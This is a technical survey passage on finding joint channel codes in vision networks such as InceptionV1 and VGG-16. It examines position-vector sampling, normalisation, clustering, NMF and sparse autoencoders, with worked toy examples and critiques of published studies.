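Sampling several positions per image takes less computation per vector, because the network runs only once per image however many vectors one keeps. In a 28 × 28 layer, ten positions are about 1.3% of the grid (10 / 784). If a wheel fills four positions, ten random ones include part of it in only about 5% of the images that contain a wheel. Collecting 500 wheel vectors therefore takes about 9,800 such images at ten positions each, or 98,000 at one position each.

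Even in such a sparse sample, some patches overlap. At pool3, two random positions have overlapping patches about one time in eight, so of the 45 pairs that ten positions form, five or six overlap per image on average. A minimum distance between positions would prevent this. With or without one, the later split should put all the vectors from an image in either the training data or the test data. If it assigns vectors individually, a test vector can have a near-duplicate in the training data, and the pattern will seem to generalise better than it does.

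Rare concepts can disappear from even a very large sample. Suppose a concept occurs in one image in a thousand and fills a single position. A million images contain it a thousand times, but sampling one of mixed4c's 144 inner positions at random from each image would include it only about seven times. Those seven vectors are easy to lose in a grid-cell average or a large neighbouring cluster.

### Uniform sampling or sampling by activation size

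Uniform sampling picks up each kind of content as often as it appears in the images, including background. If objects cover a fifth of a typical photograph, four vectors in five come from sky, grass and walls, and an algorithm that looks for a fixed number of groups will use most of those groups for background. For this reason, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) samples ten positions per image with probability proportional to activation size.

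Sampling vectors in proportion to their length can greatly increase the share that come from objects. In a 28 × 28 grid with 600 background vectors of length 1 and 184 object vectors of length 10, ten draws include an average of 7.5 object vectors, compared with 2.3 under uniform sampling.

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) goes further and trains sparse autoencoders on only the ten longest vectors in each image. These small networks rewrite each vector as a sum of a few learned directions. Since the longest vectors often lie side by side on the same object, this choice probably also makes the sample more repetitive.

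Both methods assume that strong activation indicates important content. But a layer might represent fog or a smooth wall by low activity in most channels, and a sample of long vectors would then miss those concepts. After proportional sampling, weighting each vector by the inverse of its length corrects the frequencies, but no weighting can correct a sample of the ten longest vectors, because the other positions had no chance of being included. In a 28 × 28 layer, such a sample therefore provides no evidence about whether a single concept dominates each of the other 774 patches.

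### One class or many, crops or whole images

Using images of one class provides many examples of each part and makes the groups in the data easier to name. Wang and colleagues, for instance, sampled random positions from one type of vehicle at a time. But such a sample can hide polysemantic patterns. A pattern that responds to both wheels and clock faces will look like a pure wheel pattern if all the images show cars. A sensible check is to find the pattern with images of one class and then see what else it responds to in images of many classes.

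For their class atlases, Carter and colleagues keep images of every kind but select vectors by how much they contribute to one class score. If they keep only the vectors that support "snorkel" more than any other class, they lose the fish, because the fish vectors support "snorkel" strongly and some other class even more.

Cropping each image to the object removes much of the background and evens out the scale. A car 112 pixels wide might have wheels 20 pixels across. Enlarging the car to 224 pixels makes the wheels 40 pixels across, so they nearly fill the 44-pixel patches of pool3. Without the crop, wheels of different sizes would produce different vectors, and the same concept might split into several groups.

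But crops require someone to draw a box around each object, and they place the object right against the padding. They also remove its surroundings, so they can't show whether a "wheel" vector depends on the road beneath the wheel. Crops can still contain some background, and Wang and colleagues obtained some groups of sky and railway track even from cropped vehicles.

### Unit length or original length

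Scaling each vector to unit length keeps only its direction, as cosine similarity does. Wang and colleagues report that this step was crucial to the quality of their groups. However, it makes weak vectors count as much as strong ones. A patch of blank wall may produce (0.1, 0.3), which is mostly noise, but scaling maps it to the same vector as a strong pattern of (3, 9). Dropping vectors below some minimum length before scaling limits the problem but adds another arbitrary threshold.

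The argument for keeping the vectors' length is that later layers respond to it, as in the example of the cougar that became a cheetah. Black and colleagues clustered InceptionV1's position vectors with HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions and can leave other points unassigned, and found that most clusters had a single meaning. They argue that small enough regions of the space should have one meaning because the network transforms nearby vectors in similar ways. Scaling the vectors to unit length merges regions that lie in the same direction at different distances from zero.

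Another option is to divide each channel by its largest absolute value in the dataset, as Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022) do in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*. They reason that a value of 1 in one channel may matter as much to the next layer as a value of 10 in another. Zero stays zero, so an absent feature remains absent. Unlike scaling to unit length, this changes the direction of the vectors. For example, if the largest values of two channels are 10 and 1, the vector (10, 1) becomes (1, 1). It can also make a nearly inactive channel as influential as an active one, and a single extreme image can set the scale for a whole channel. A finding is therefore more convincing if it holds under several normalisations.

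### What pooling over positions removes

Bäuerle and colleagues then cluster whole images. For each channel, they replace the grid of activations with a summary: the maximum, the minimum and maximum, the mean, or the mean and standard deviation. They do this to remove the effect of location, since an animal can appear at the top or the bottom of a picture and still be the same concept. HDBSCAN then groups images with similar summaries. In a late layer of a ResNet, for example, they found a group of images showing people holding fish, which matches the known tendency of ImageNet's tench photographs to include people holding the fish.

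Pooling loses the information about which channels were active at the same position. Take the toy layer's wheel (3, 3), window (3, 0) and road (0, 3), and two images with only two positions each:

| Image | Position 1 | Position 2 | Minimum | Maximum | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel and blank wall | (3, 3) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (3, 3) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Window and road | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, 0) | (3, 3) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) |

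The position vectors differ completely, but all four summaries are identical. Similar summaries across a group of images are therefore evidence that the same channels are active somewhere in each image, but the hypothesis requires them to be active together at one position. In the group of people holding fish, the person and the fish may well activate different channels at different positions.

*Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) finds that absolute position can survive average pooling over the whole grid, because the network encodes it in which channels are active. For example, a channel that responds mainly near the left edge still has a high average when something appears there.

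Bäuerle and colleagues also ran their method without pooling and found fewer patterns. Their unpooled version treats an image's entire grid as one long vector, so a dog on the left and the same dog on the right have high values in different entries and appear dissimilar. Sampling position vectors avoids this problem without pooling, because each position becomes a separate row in the table and the two dogs produce similar rows. Their result is therefore not clear evidence against using positions.

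## Testing the hypothesis by clustering the samples

Clustering groups similar vectors from the sampled positions without using labels. If wheels have a characteristic pattern over channels, many wheel vectors should end up in the same group. A new vector's distance from the centre of that group should then indicate whether its patch shows a wheel.

However, coherent groups can form without a joint code. Suppose a layer gave each part its own channel, with wheels at (3, 0, 0), windows at (0, 3, 0) and road at (0, 0, 3). A clustering algorithm would separate the three perfectly, although no concept needs more than one channel. The algorithm uses only the distances between vectors, which don't show whether the groups line up with the channels. Testing for a joint code therefore requires comparing the groups with the best single channels on new images, as Wang and colleagues did for vehicle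 parts.

### From position vectors to part detectors

In *Discovering Internal Representations from Object-CNNs Using Population Encoding*, the first version of the study, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015) expect joint patterns because many filters act on the same patch of the image and many of their responses are nonzero. This motivates the hypothesis but is not yet evidence for it, because a channel can be active for reasons unrelated to the part in question.

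The network was VGG-16, trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Wang and colleagues treated cars, aeroplanes, bicycles, motorbikes, buses and trains separately, and for each class they did the following:

1. They cropped the vehicles out of the photographs and resized each crop so that its short side measured 224 pixels.
2. They ran one part of the images through the network, saved position vectors from random positions, and kept the other images for testing.
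3. They scaled every vector to length 1.
4. They grouped the vectors with K-means++, using as many clusters as the layer has channels, which is 512 at pool4.
5. They merged clusters that overlapped.

K-means starts with K centres. It assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. K-means++ adds a rule that spreads out the starting centres. The algorithm always returns K groups, even from data without natural groups, so the choice of K is partly arbitrary.

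Merging makes the result less dependent on that choice. Wang and colleagues rated each cluster k by the Davies–Bouldin index,

DB(k) = max over m ≠ k of ( σ(k) + σ(m) ) / d(k, m)

where σ is the average distance of a cluster's vectors from its centre and d is the distance between two centres. If two clusters have average distances of 0.2 and 0.3, the ratio is 1.0 when their centres are 0.5 apart and 0.5 when they are 1 apart. Low values mean tight, well-separated clusters. They ranked the clusters by this index, with a bonus for large ones. Starting at the top of the ranking, they drew a sphere around each centre that enclosed 95% of the cluster's vectors, and absorbed every lower-ranked cluster that had more than half of its own vectors inside the sphere. For cars, this reduced 512 clusters to 176. The other classes kept between 201 and 257.

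They used a cluster as a detector by measuring the distance between its centre and each position vector of a test image, and counting a detection wherever the distance fell below a threshold. A detection was correct if it lay close enough to a hand-labelled part, for example within 56 pixels. Varying the threshold gives the average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that summarises precision (the share of detections that are correct) over all levels of recall (the share of labelled parts detected).

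Such a detector is closely related to the lists of channel weights described earlier. For a vector v of length 1 and a centre c, the squared Euclidean distance is

|v − c|² = 1 + |c|² − 2 (v · c)

For a given cluster, only the last term changes from patch to patch, so ranking patches by distance is the same as ranking them by a weighted sum of the scaled activations, with the entries of the centre as weights. Each cluster defines a direction, and the experiment compares these directions with single channels.

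### How well clusters detect parts

The first test used seven labelled keypoints on cars. For each keypoint, Wang and colleagues reported the best single channel and the best cluster. They also trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that learns its channel weights from labelled position vectors. These are the average precisions at pool4:

| Keypoint | Best of 512 channels | Best of 64 clusters | Best of 176 merged clusters | Best of 512 clusters | Supervised classifier |
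|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Windscreen | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Rear window | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Headlight | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Rear light | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Front | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Side | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Mean | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.58 |

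The merged clusters beat the best channel on six of the seven keypoints, and the 512 original clusters beat it on all seven. The gain varies a lot. One channel already detects wheels with an average precision of 0.86, so the clusters can't add much there, but for rear lights the score almost doubles.

The number of clusters matters more for small parts than for wheels. Going from 512 clusters to 64 lowers the wheel score by only 0.01, but the headlight score falls from 0.53 to 0.29, below the best channel's score. With so few clusters, headlights probably share a cluster with other things. Even so, the mean score is slightly higher for 64 clusters than for 512 channels.

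The supervised classifier shows that position vectors contain more information about parts than the clusters extract. One likely reason is that pool4 activations are never negative, so the entries of a centre can't be negative either. An active channel can therefore count directly as evidence for a headlight, but it can count against one only indirectly, because the extra activity lengthens the vector, and scaling the vector then shrinks its other entries. The classifier can give such a channel a negative weight. Wang and colleagues call the classifier an upper bound for methods that learn without labels, but it isn't a strict one, since the unmerged motorbike clusters reached 0.47 in the first version of the study and the classifier reached 0.44.

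Keypoints cover only a small part of a vehicle, so Wang and colleagues also had people draw boxes around many more parts in roughly 10,000 images. The resulting dataset, ImageNetPart, includes 35 car parts. The best clusters averaged 0.53 on these parts and the best channels 0.36, and the clusters did better on 34 of the 35. On the nine parts where the best channel scored at least 0.68, the channels averaged 0.79 and the clusters 0.94. On the other 26, the channels averaged 0.21 and the clusters 0.39, so clusters nearly doubled the score but still detected the parts poorly.

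The gain was smaller for most other classes: from 0.28 to 0.37 for aeroplanes, 0.75 to 0.83 for bicycles, 0.53 to 0.67 for motorbikes and 0.43 to 0.53 for buses. The first version reported no gain on aeroplane keypoints, where the merged clusters scored 0.22 and both the unmerged clusters and the channels scored 0.24. Wang and colleagues attribute the low scores of all methods on aeroplanes to the large variation in viewpoint. The patterns also hold outside the ImageNet photographs. When the clusters learned from ImageNet were tested on photographs from another collection, PASCAL VOC, the merged clusters beat the channels by 0.40 to 0.32 for cars and 0.35 to 0.28 for aeroplanes.

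Viewpoint also affects the clusters. Wheels seen from the front and wheels seen from the side formed separate clusters, so a cluster captures one appearance of a wheel rather than wheels in general. Wang and colleagues split the test images into five viewpoints and kept the best viewpoint for each car keypoint. The means rose to 0.58 for channels, 0.67 for the unmerged clusters and 0.78 for the classifier, but the clusters' lead over the channels hardly changed.

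Without scaling to unit length, the 512 clusters scored only 0.35 on the car keypoints, below the 0.38 of the best channels, so the clusters' advantage depends on scaling. Scaling alone doesn't produce it, though. When Wang and colleagues also divided each channel's activation by the length of its position vector, the channels' mean only went from 0.38 to 0.37. The divided activation is the cosine between the position vector and that channel's axis. The channels' 0.37 and the scaled clusters' 0.48 therefore compare 512 channel axes with 512 tilted directions under the same scoring rule, which makes this the cleanest comparison in the study. The results also suggest that a part's identity lies in the proportions between channels much more than in their absolute values.

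### Is the comparison fair?

Wang and colleagues fitted the clusters to one class at a time, while the network's channels serve a thousand classes. This favours the clusters, because all 512 K-means centres can be used for differences between parts of cars, but the network may need most of its 512 channels for dogs, birds and furniture. The merged clusters for the six vehicle classes alone total 1,328. A fairer comparison would sort vectors from all thousand classes into 512 groups and then look for the best wheel detector among them. The clusters' advantage would probably shrink, because many car parts would no longer have their own centre.

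Testing only on images of cars also hides polysemantic responses in both channels and clusters. Testing on images of many classes would probably lower both scores, but it isn't obvious which would fall further.

Wang and colleagues picked the best detector for each part by the same score that they reported. The best of hundreds of candidates usually scores high partly by chance, so the reported values are somewhat too high. This favours the 512 channels over the 176 merged clusters, because chance raises the top score more when there are more candidates. The difference is small. If the chance variation followed a normal distribution, the best of 512 would on average lie about 3.0 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 176 about 2.7. When both sides have 512 candidates, the clusters' lead grows from 0.07 to 0.10. Selecting the best detector and having different numbers of candidates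 therefore cannot explain why the clusters do better. The classifier has only one detector per part, so its score is not inflated in this way, and its true lead over both is probably a little larger than it appears.

The allowance of 56 pixels is generous, equal to three and a half steps of the pool4 grid. On a crop of 400 × 224 pixels with two visible wheels, up to about a fifth of all positions lie within 56 pixels of a wheel. A detector that responds to the ground beneath a car could therefore score fairly well as a wheel detector. The same allowance applies to channels and clusters, so it doesn't clearly favour either, but it weakens the conclusion that a high-scoring pattern represents the wheel itself.

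Despite these objections, the study still shows that for most parts of a vehicle, a combination of channels fitted to that kind of vehicle detects the part better than any existing channel. The most serious weakness is that each combination is fitted to one class, and no experiment in the study measures how much of the advantage comes from this fitting. Wang and colleagues also didn't test whether the network uses the patterns.

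### What the clusters contain

Wang and colleagues also judged the clusters by eye. They estimate that at pool4, the patches look alike in roughly 70% of clusters but only about 30% of channels. To show the difference, they averaged the edges and the colours of the 500 best patches for a cluster or channel. The averages were sharper for clusters.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the detection scores, because the way of selecting patches favours the clusters. Patches that strongly activate one channel can differ in the other 511, while patches close to a cluster's centre are similar in all 512. The cluster patches would look more alike even in a layer where each concept had its own channel, since they would also tend to share the background, lighting and viewpoint. The estimates are also informal, and would have been more convincing if they had come from independent raters who didn't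 know which patches came from clusters.

A tight cluster can also have a low detection score. In the first version of the study, two clusters that looked very coherent captured horizontal structures and textures, which had no labels. Such clusters score low because the labels are incomplete, not because the clusters encode nothing.

Other clusters responded to several parts. One covered side windows and front windows, and another covered the lower edge of a car's side and of its front bumper, each with some ground beneath it. To study such cases, Wang and colleagues matched each cluster with a set of two, three or four parts and counted it as an error if the cluster missed any of them. The scores rose considerably, and most clusters responded mainly to one to three parts.

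Part of this increase would occur by chance. With 35 car parts there are 59,500 possible sets of two to four, so the best set benefits from luck far more than the best single part does. A set also has more correct locations than a single part, which makes accidental hits more likely. Scores for random sets of parts would have shown how much of the increase to expect by chance. The examples are still plausible, because the windows and lower edges look similar in small patches.

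A cluster that covers two kinds of window doesn't contradict the one-concept claim. Each of its patches may still show only one window, and the code is just coarser than the labels. The definitions of the parts are a bigger problem. Wang and colleagues wanted each part to correspond to one visual pattern, and for cars this led to descriptions such as "side mirror and side window and wind shield" or "front bumper and ground". In ordinary language, such patches contain two or three concepts. A cluster can detect the mixture reliably, but we can't tell from this whether the network represents the mirror and the window separately.

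Most parts have several clusters, since there are at least four times as many clusters as parts. According to Wang and colleagues, the clusters for one part typically cover different, partly overlapping regions of it. They mention that combining these clusters raised average precision by a mean of 0.25, in work that was in preparation at the time. If the combined detectors use clusters at different positions, the gain is evidence against the sufficiency claim, because a single position vector would miss much of what identifies the part. But they don't explain how they combined the clusters, so the gain could also come from combining different appearances at one position.

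### Density clustering in InceptionV1

Black and colleagues used HDBSCAN on InceptionV1. Unlike K-means, this algorithm can leave vectors unassigned and determines the number of clusters from the data. Their pictures come from inception4c (called mixed4c in the activation atlas) and include clusters for specific types of animal. They randomly chose which clusters to display from those with enough images, so the examples were not hand-picked.

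The clustered vectors come from the first branch of the layer. In the usual PyTorch implementation, this branch consists of 1 × 1 filters and supplies 128 of the layer's 512 channels. All its units at a position share the same theoretical receptive field, so the mismatch in receptive fields between branches doesn't affect the result. But any pattern that involves the other 384 channels is missing from the data.

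Black and colleagues don't report, in the main text or the appendices, how many images they sampled or which HDBSCAN settings they used. They describe the data as "the activations for one spatial dimension", which presumably means vectors from single positions, but this doesn't make clear whether they used the same position in every image. They also don't report how many vectors were left unclustered. If half were, single-meaning clusters would be evidence for the one-concept claim only for the other half.

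Black and colleagues don't assume that a shared receptive field gives a vector its meaning. Their argument that nearby vectors should share a meaning would also apply to a fully connected layer, and they found single-meaning clusters in the language model GPT-2, which has no image patches. Their result is therefore compatible with the hypothesis but doesn't test whether the shared receptive field matters. They also didn't measure how well clusters and single channels detect the same concept.

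Black and colleagues explain that sorting vectors into N clusters amounts to describing them with N features, exactly one of which is active in each vector. They consider this far from ideal and would prefer a description that allows several active features. Representing mixtures with clusters requires a separate cluster for each combination of concepts. If there are 30 concepts and each patch contains one or two, there are 30 + 435 = 465 combinations, nearly as many as the 512 clusters Wang and colleagues started with. Allowing three concepts per patch adds 4,060 more combinations. Most of those would be too rare to form their own cluster, so K-means would assign their vectors to a cluster that matches only part of the content, and HDBSCAN might leave them out.

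Black and colleagues partly defend clustering. They argue that if later layers respond to each combination of features in its own way, each combination behaves like a feature. One of them, Sharkey, later called the method a "non-decompositional approach" and added that a small region has one meaning only at one level of abstraction. On this view, a cluster for "mirror, window and windscreen" has one meaning as a view of a car's front corner but three as a list of parts. Single-meaning clusters give little support to the one-concept claim, because whoever names a cluster can choose the level at which it counts as one concept. Methods that split a position vector into several simultaneous components avoid this problem.

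### Grouping channels by where they peak

A different approach groups the channels instead of the position vectors. Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2023), in *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts*, define a concept as a set of channels that respond most strongly at nearly the same place in each image. They used VGG-16 and ResNet-18, retrained to tell cats from dogs, and proceeded as follows:

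1. They divided each of 512 images into patches that didn't overlap.
2. They fed each patch to the network separately and recorded the total activation of every channel in the last convolutional layer.
3. For every channel, they noted the row and column of the five patches in each image that activated it most.
4. They joined these coordinates into one list of 512 × 5 × 2 = 5,120 numbers per channel.
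5. They grouped channels with similar lists using K-means.

The researchers added groups until another one brought little improvement, stopping at nine for VGG-16 and eleven for ResNet-18. The last layer of each network has 512 channels, so groups average about 57 members in VGG-16 and 47 in ResNet-18. The patch size was a compromise, because smaller patches gave more compact groups but captured fewer structures that people could recognise.

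To see what a group represents, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues set all the other channels to zero. They then covered parts of an image and measured how far the image moved in a ranking by class score. If covering a region moved the image far, that region is important to the group. Unlike clustering position vectors, this method connects the group to the network's output.

Twenty-four people looked at the highlighted regions for six groups per network and named the animal parts they saw. They largely agreed, most often on eyes and muzzles, but the highlighted part often differed between cats and dogs. One VGG-16 group highlighted the ears of cats but the muzzles and eyes of dogs. Another highlighted the eyes of cats but the muzzles and paws of dogs. The channels in these groups peak together, but the groups don't correspond to one concept across both animals.

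A second experiment used networks trained to distinguish warblers from sparrows, and photographs with 15 labelled bird parts. For each group, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues took the 100 images that activated it most and found the labelled part nearest the centre of the highlighted region. On average, a group's two most frequent parts accounted for only 21% of its images in VGG-16 and 19% in ResNet-18. In about a quarter of the images, the highlighted region was background. If the remaining 75 highlights fell on the 15 parts at random, the two most frequent parts would still account for about 16% of the images. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that a group represents a particular bird part.

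Channels that peak at the same place also don't necessarily form a joint code, because two channels that both peak on eyes may each detect eyes well alone. Evidence for a joint code would be that the group identifies eyes better than its best member does, but Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues didn't make that comparison. In photographs of cats and dogs, many channels may peak on the face because it is the most distinctive region, so groups of randomly chosen channels would be a useful control.

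The method can also miss a joint code. In the two-channel toy layer, the two channels identify a wheel only in combination. In images without wheels, channel 1 peaks on windows and channel 2 on road, so if most images lack wheels, K-means will place the channels in different groups. More generally, K-means assigns each channel to only one group, whereas superposition requires channels to take part in several patterns.

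Finally, the recorded peaks differ somewhat from the shared responses that the hypothesis describes. The network processes each patch without its surroundings, and the total activation sums over all positions on the resulting grid, so two channels can share a peak patch while being active at different positions within it. The channels in a group might work together, but testing this would require position vectors from whole images.

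## Separating several concepts at one position

A decomposition expresses a position vector as a weighted sum of directions. If a patch shows both a wheel and a car window, the sum should include a direction for each, whereas clustering has to put the patch in a single group.

### Why a vector may be a sum

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, state the assumption behind most decompositions as

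x = b + Σ a(i) · d(i)

where x is the activation vector, d(i) is the direction of feature i, a(i) is the amount of that feature, and b is a constant vector.

The way a convolution works gives this some support. Before the nonlinear function, a unit's value is a weighted sum over its inputs. If a wheel occupies the left half of those inputs and a car window the right half, the sum splits into a wheel part and a window part.

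After the nonlinear steps, this addition is no longer exact. Suppose the wheel contributes 3 to a channel and the window contributes −2. With ReLU, the wheel alone gives 3 and the window alone gives 0, but together they give 1 instead of 3. Max pooling can erase a concept. If the toy layer's wheel (3, 3) and window (3, 0) lie side by side and a pooling layer takes the maximum of each channel, the result is (3, 3). A wheel alone would give the same vector, so no decomposition can recover the window from it. The sum is therefore an approximation, and it may fit some layers better than others.

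### Non-negative matrix factorisation

Let A be the table of sampled activations, with one row per position vector and one column per channel. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) looks for a table D, whose rows are directions, and a table Z, whose rows give the amounts for each vector:

minimise ‖A − ZD‖² subject to Z ≥ 0 and D ≥ 0

The squared double bars denote the sum of all squared entries. Each row of Z is the code of one position vector. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show in *Archetypal SAE* that K-means solves the same problem under the stricter rule that each code contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

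NMF assumes that concepts only add and never cancel, and it requires non-negative activations. Layers that end in ReLU meet this requirement, but layers in newer networks such as ConvNeXt often don't, so Fel and colleagues used variants that relax it. NMF doesn't limit how many concepts a vector may contain.

The researcher has to choose fewer directions than there are channels. If the numbers are equal, each direction in D can be a single channel and Z can equal A, which gives zero error but reveals nothing. Plain NMF is therefore poorly suited to finding superposition, where features outnumber channels. In the two-channel toy layer, the two directions can be window and road, with every wheel represented as one window plus one road, again with zero error.

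### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can have many more directions than the layer has channels, because it charges for using them. A small network computes the code z from the position vector x, and a weighted sum of directions then rebuilds the vector:

z = ReLU(Wx + c)

x̂ = b + Σ z(i) · d(i)

Training adjusts the weights W, the constants b and c, and the directions d(i) to minimise the average of

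‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ z(i)

Minimizing the squared error makes the reconstruction accurate, minimizing the penalty keeps the code small, and λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. The directions usually have a fixed length, since training could otherwise lower the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the amounts. Gorton lets the lengths vary but multiplies each amount in the penalty by the length of its direction. Either way, the penalty is proportional to the summed lengths of the pieces that make up the vector.

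The Top-K variant keeps the k largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero, instead of using a penalty. This assumes that every image patch contains roughly the same number of features, whether it shows a blank wall or a crowded street corner.

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each variant also relies on an assumption about how concepts are arranged in the activation space. A ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it suits concepts that a flat boundary can separate from everything else. Top-K features suit concepts that differ in angle and each need the same number of directions. In the paper's experiments, different variants found different concepts in the same activations.

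Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that, for finite sets of examples, one ReLU feature can separate a concept only if the smallest convex region around its examples doesn't touch the smallest convex region around all the others. Suppose the toy layer produces a faint wheel (1, 1), a strong wheel (9, 9), a strong window (9, 0) and a strong road (0, 9). The point (4.5, 4.5) lies both between the two wheels and between the window and the road, so no single ReLU feature can separate the wheels from the other two. Two features together can separate them if one is active when channel 2 exceeds half of channel 1 and the other when channel 1 exceeds half of channel 2. So even after a decomposition, a concept may be a pattern over several features.

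All these variants represent concepts as directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts this with methods that represent concepts as points, whose reconstructions must stay inside the region that the points enclose. Reconstructions from directions have no such bound, so a vector twice as long contains twice as much of the same concept. The cougar example shows that a network may respond differently to the longer vector.

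### One vector, several decompositions

Take the toy layer's wheel (3, 3), window (3, 0) and road (0, 3), and suppose a patch produces the vector (6, 3). Its cosine similarity is 0.95 with the wheel, 0.89 with the window and 0.45 with the road, so clustering by cosine would file it under "wheel". But the vector is exactly one wheel plus one window:

(3, 3) + (3, 0) = (6, 3)

It is also exactly two windows plus one road:

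(6, 0) + (0, 3) = (6, 3)

Any blend of these two descriptions fits as well. If the code may contain negative amounts, so does "three wheels minus one window minus two roads". Requiring non-negative amounts rules out that last description but can't decide between the others, which all have an error of zero. The table compares three of them:

| Description | Directions used | Sum of lengths | Sum of squared lengths |
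|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wheel + 1 window | 2 | 7.24 | 27.00 |
| 2 windows + 1 road | 2 | 9.00 | 45.00 |
| 0.75 wheel + 1.25 windows + 0.25 road | 3 | 7.68 | 24.75 |

The sum of lengths, the usual penalty in a sparse autoencoder, is lowest for one wheel plus one window. A penalty on squared lengths is lowest for the blend of all three concepts. The two shorter descriptions use the same number of directions, so neither a count of directions nor the reconstruction error of a Top-K autoencoder with k = 2 distinguishes between them.

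The concepts found in a patch depend on the strength of the penalty, λ, as well as on the activations. With directions of length 1, the best code for (6, 3) contains both the wheel and the window when λ is below about 10.2, only the wheel when λ is between 10.2 and 12.7, and nothing when λ is higher.

Real images rarely come with a known answer for checking a decomposition, so Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects drawn from sets of 9 to 20. They decomposed the networks' activations into as many directions as there were objects, and measured how accurately the best direction for each object showed whether that object was present. For ResNet-50, the accuracy was 0.76 with K-means, 0.83 with a variant of NMF and 0.82 with a Top-K autoencoder. Always answering "absent" would score 0.56 to 0.80, depending on the size of the set, so these results are less impressive than they look.

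An "archetypal" autoencoder reached 0.96. It requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, or in practice of cluster centres, so it depends on clustering. However, Fel and colleagues pooled the activations over the whole image, so their test measures how well the methods separate objects at different positions. Separating two concepts within the activation vector at one position may be harder.

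### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to the five earliest layers of InceptionV1 that earlier researchers had catalogued, from conv2d0 to mixed3b. Gorton trained each autoencoder on about five billion position vectors, counting repeats, from the sample of ten positions per image that favours large activations. The number of directions ranged from twice the number of channels, in the lowest layer, to eight times, in mixed3a and mixed3b. In mixed3a Gorton decomposed only the 3 × 3 branch, and in mixed3b only the 5 × 5 branch.

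The features were often easier to interpret than the channels that contributed most to them. In conv2d1, for example, one feature responded to a brightness gradient. Earlier attempts to classify its main channel had failed, but the autoencoder split that channel's activity into gradients of several orientations, colour contrast and textured edges. In mixed3b, a channel that responded most strongly to boundaries with fur on one side contributed to both a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one. Gorton also looked at images from ten levels of activation to avoid judging features only by their strongest examples.

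The best-known result concerns curves. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) had described a family of channels that respond to curved lines, each preferring a certain orientation, and reported that together they cover all orientations. Gorton presented synthetic curves of many orientations and radii to the network and found features that match these channels, as well as others that respond most strongly at orientations where no channel does. This is compatible with the channels covering all orientations if they are broadly tuned, because a curve between two preferred orientations can then still activate both neighbouring channels.

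That possibility also makes the additional detectors harder to interpret. The network may encode a curve's orientation by the balance between neighbouring channels, much as cells in the motor cortex encode a direction of movement. An autoencoder could still give each common balance its own direction, because this lowers the penalty. In the toy layer, separate directions for one window and one road have a total length of 6, while a single direction that covers both has a length of 4.24. The additional detectors are evidence for joint patterns that respond to curves in a regular way, but they don't show whether the network has separate features for these orientations or one continuous code.

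Gorton also examined a channel that responds to curves in two very different orientations, which looked like a case of superposition. The autoencoder divided it mainly into three features: one for each curve and one for both. Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was an artifact of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties. As the penalty rose, the double-curve feature became weaker and the single-curve features became stronger.

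This is a real-network counterpart of the (6, 3) example. The trend fits Gorton's suspicion, but the stronger penalty could also have caused the split, since the activations don't show which penalty is correct. The next layer would provide useful evidence, because if units there give the two curves different weights, the network treats them as separate features.

Gorton describes the work as a very early report and its results as examples. Gorton believes these examples represent a general trend but doesn't try to show this systematically. The paper therefore establishes that such features exist, but not how common they are or how often an autoencoder improves on the channels.

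### Features spread over branches

Gorton decomposed single branches on the assumption that each feature would stay within the branch whose filter size suits it best. A later experiment, reported in an appendix, contradicted this. Gorton trained an autoencoder on all branches of mixed3b together and measured how much of each feature's direction came from the 5 × 5 branch. The share ranged from almost nothing to about 80%. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated in that branch, but many other features seemed to spread over several branches. In preliminary results, mixed4e looked similar, and most features in mixed5b were spread even more widely.

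Joint codes can therefore combine units with unequal receptive fields. By the arithmetic for Inception modules, the fields in mixed3b are 59 pixels wide for the 1 × 1 branch, 75 for the 3 × 3 branch and 91 for the 5 × 5 branch. A feature that draws on all three branches combines units that share a position but have only the inner 59 × 59 pixels in common, which is 42% of the largest field.

In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov extends the analysis to the middle layers, mixed4a to mixed4e. He trained a Top-K autoencoder on each whole layer, with k = 32 and 16 times as many directions as channels. The features that draw most on the 5 × 5 branches mainly respond to complex geometric shapes in mixed4a, to animals in particular poses or places in mixed4b, and to particular species in mixed4d and mixed4e. In mixed4d, colour features draw largely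 on the 1 × 1 branch.

These shares have to be compared with a baseline, which is the share for a direction with equal weights on all channels. Bozoukov considers a feature in mixed4c specialised because about 40% of its norm comes from the 5 × 5 branch, which has 64 of the layer's 512 channels. If "norm" means Euclidean length, as it usually does, the baseline is √(64/512), or 35%. If it means the sum of the weights, the baseline is 12.5%, and 40% would be a strong concentration. Gorton's most specialised features are well above the baseline under either definition, since the baselines for the 5 × 5 branch of mixed3b are 45% and 20%.

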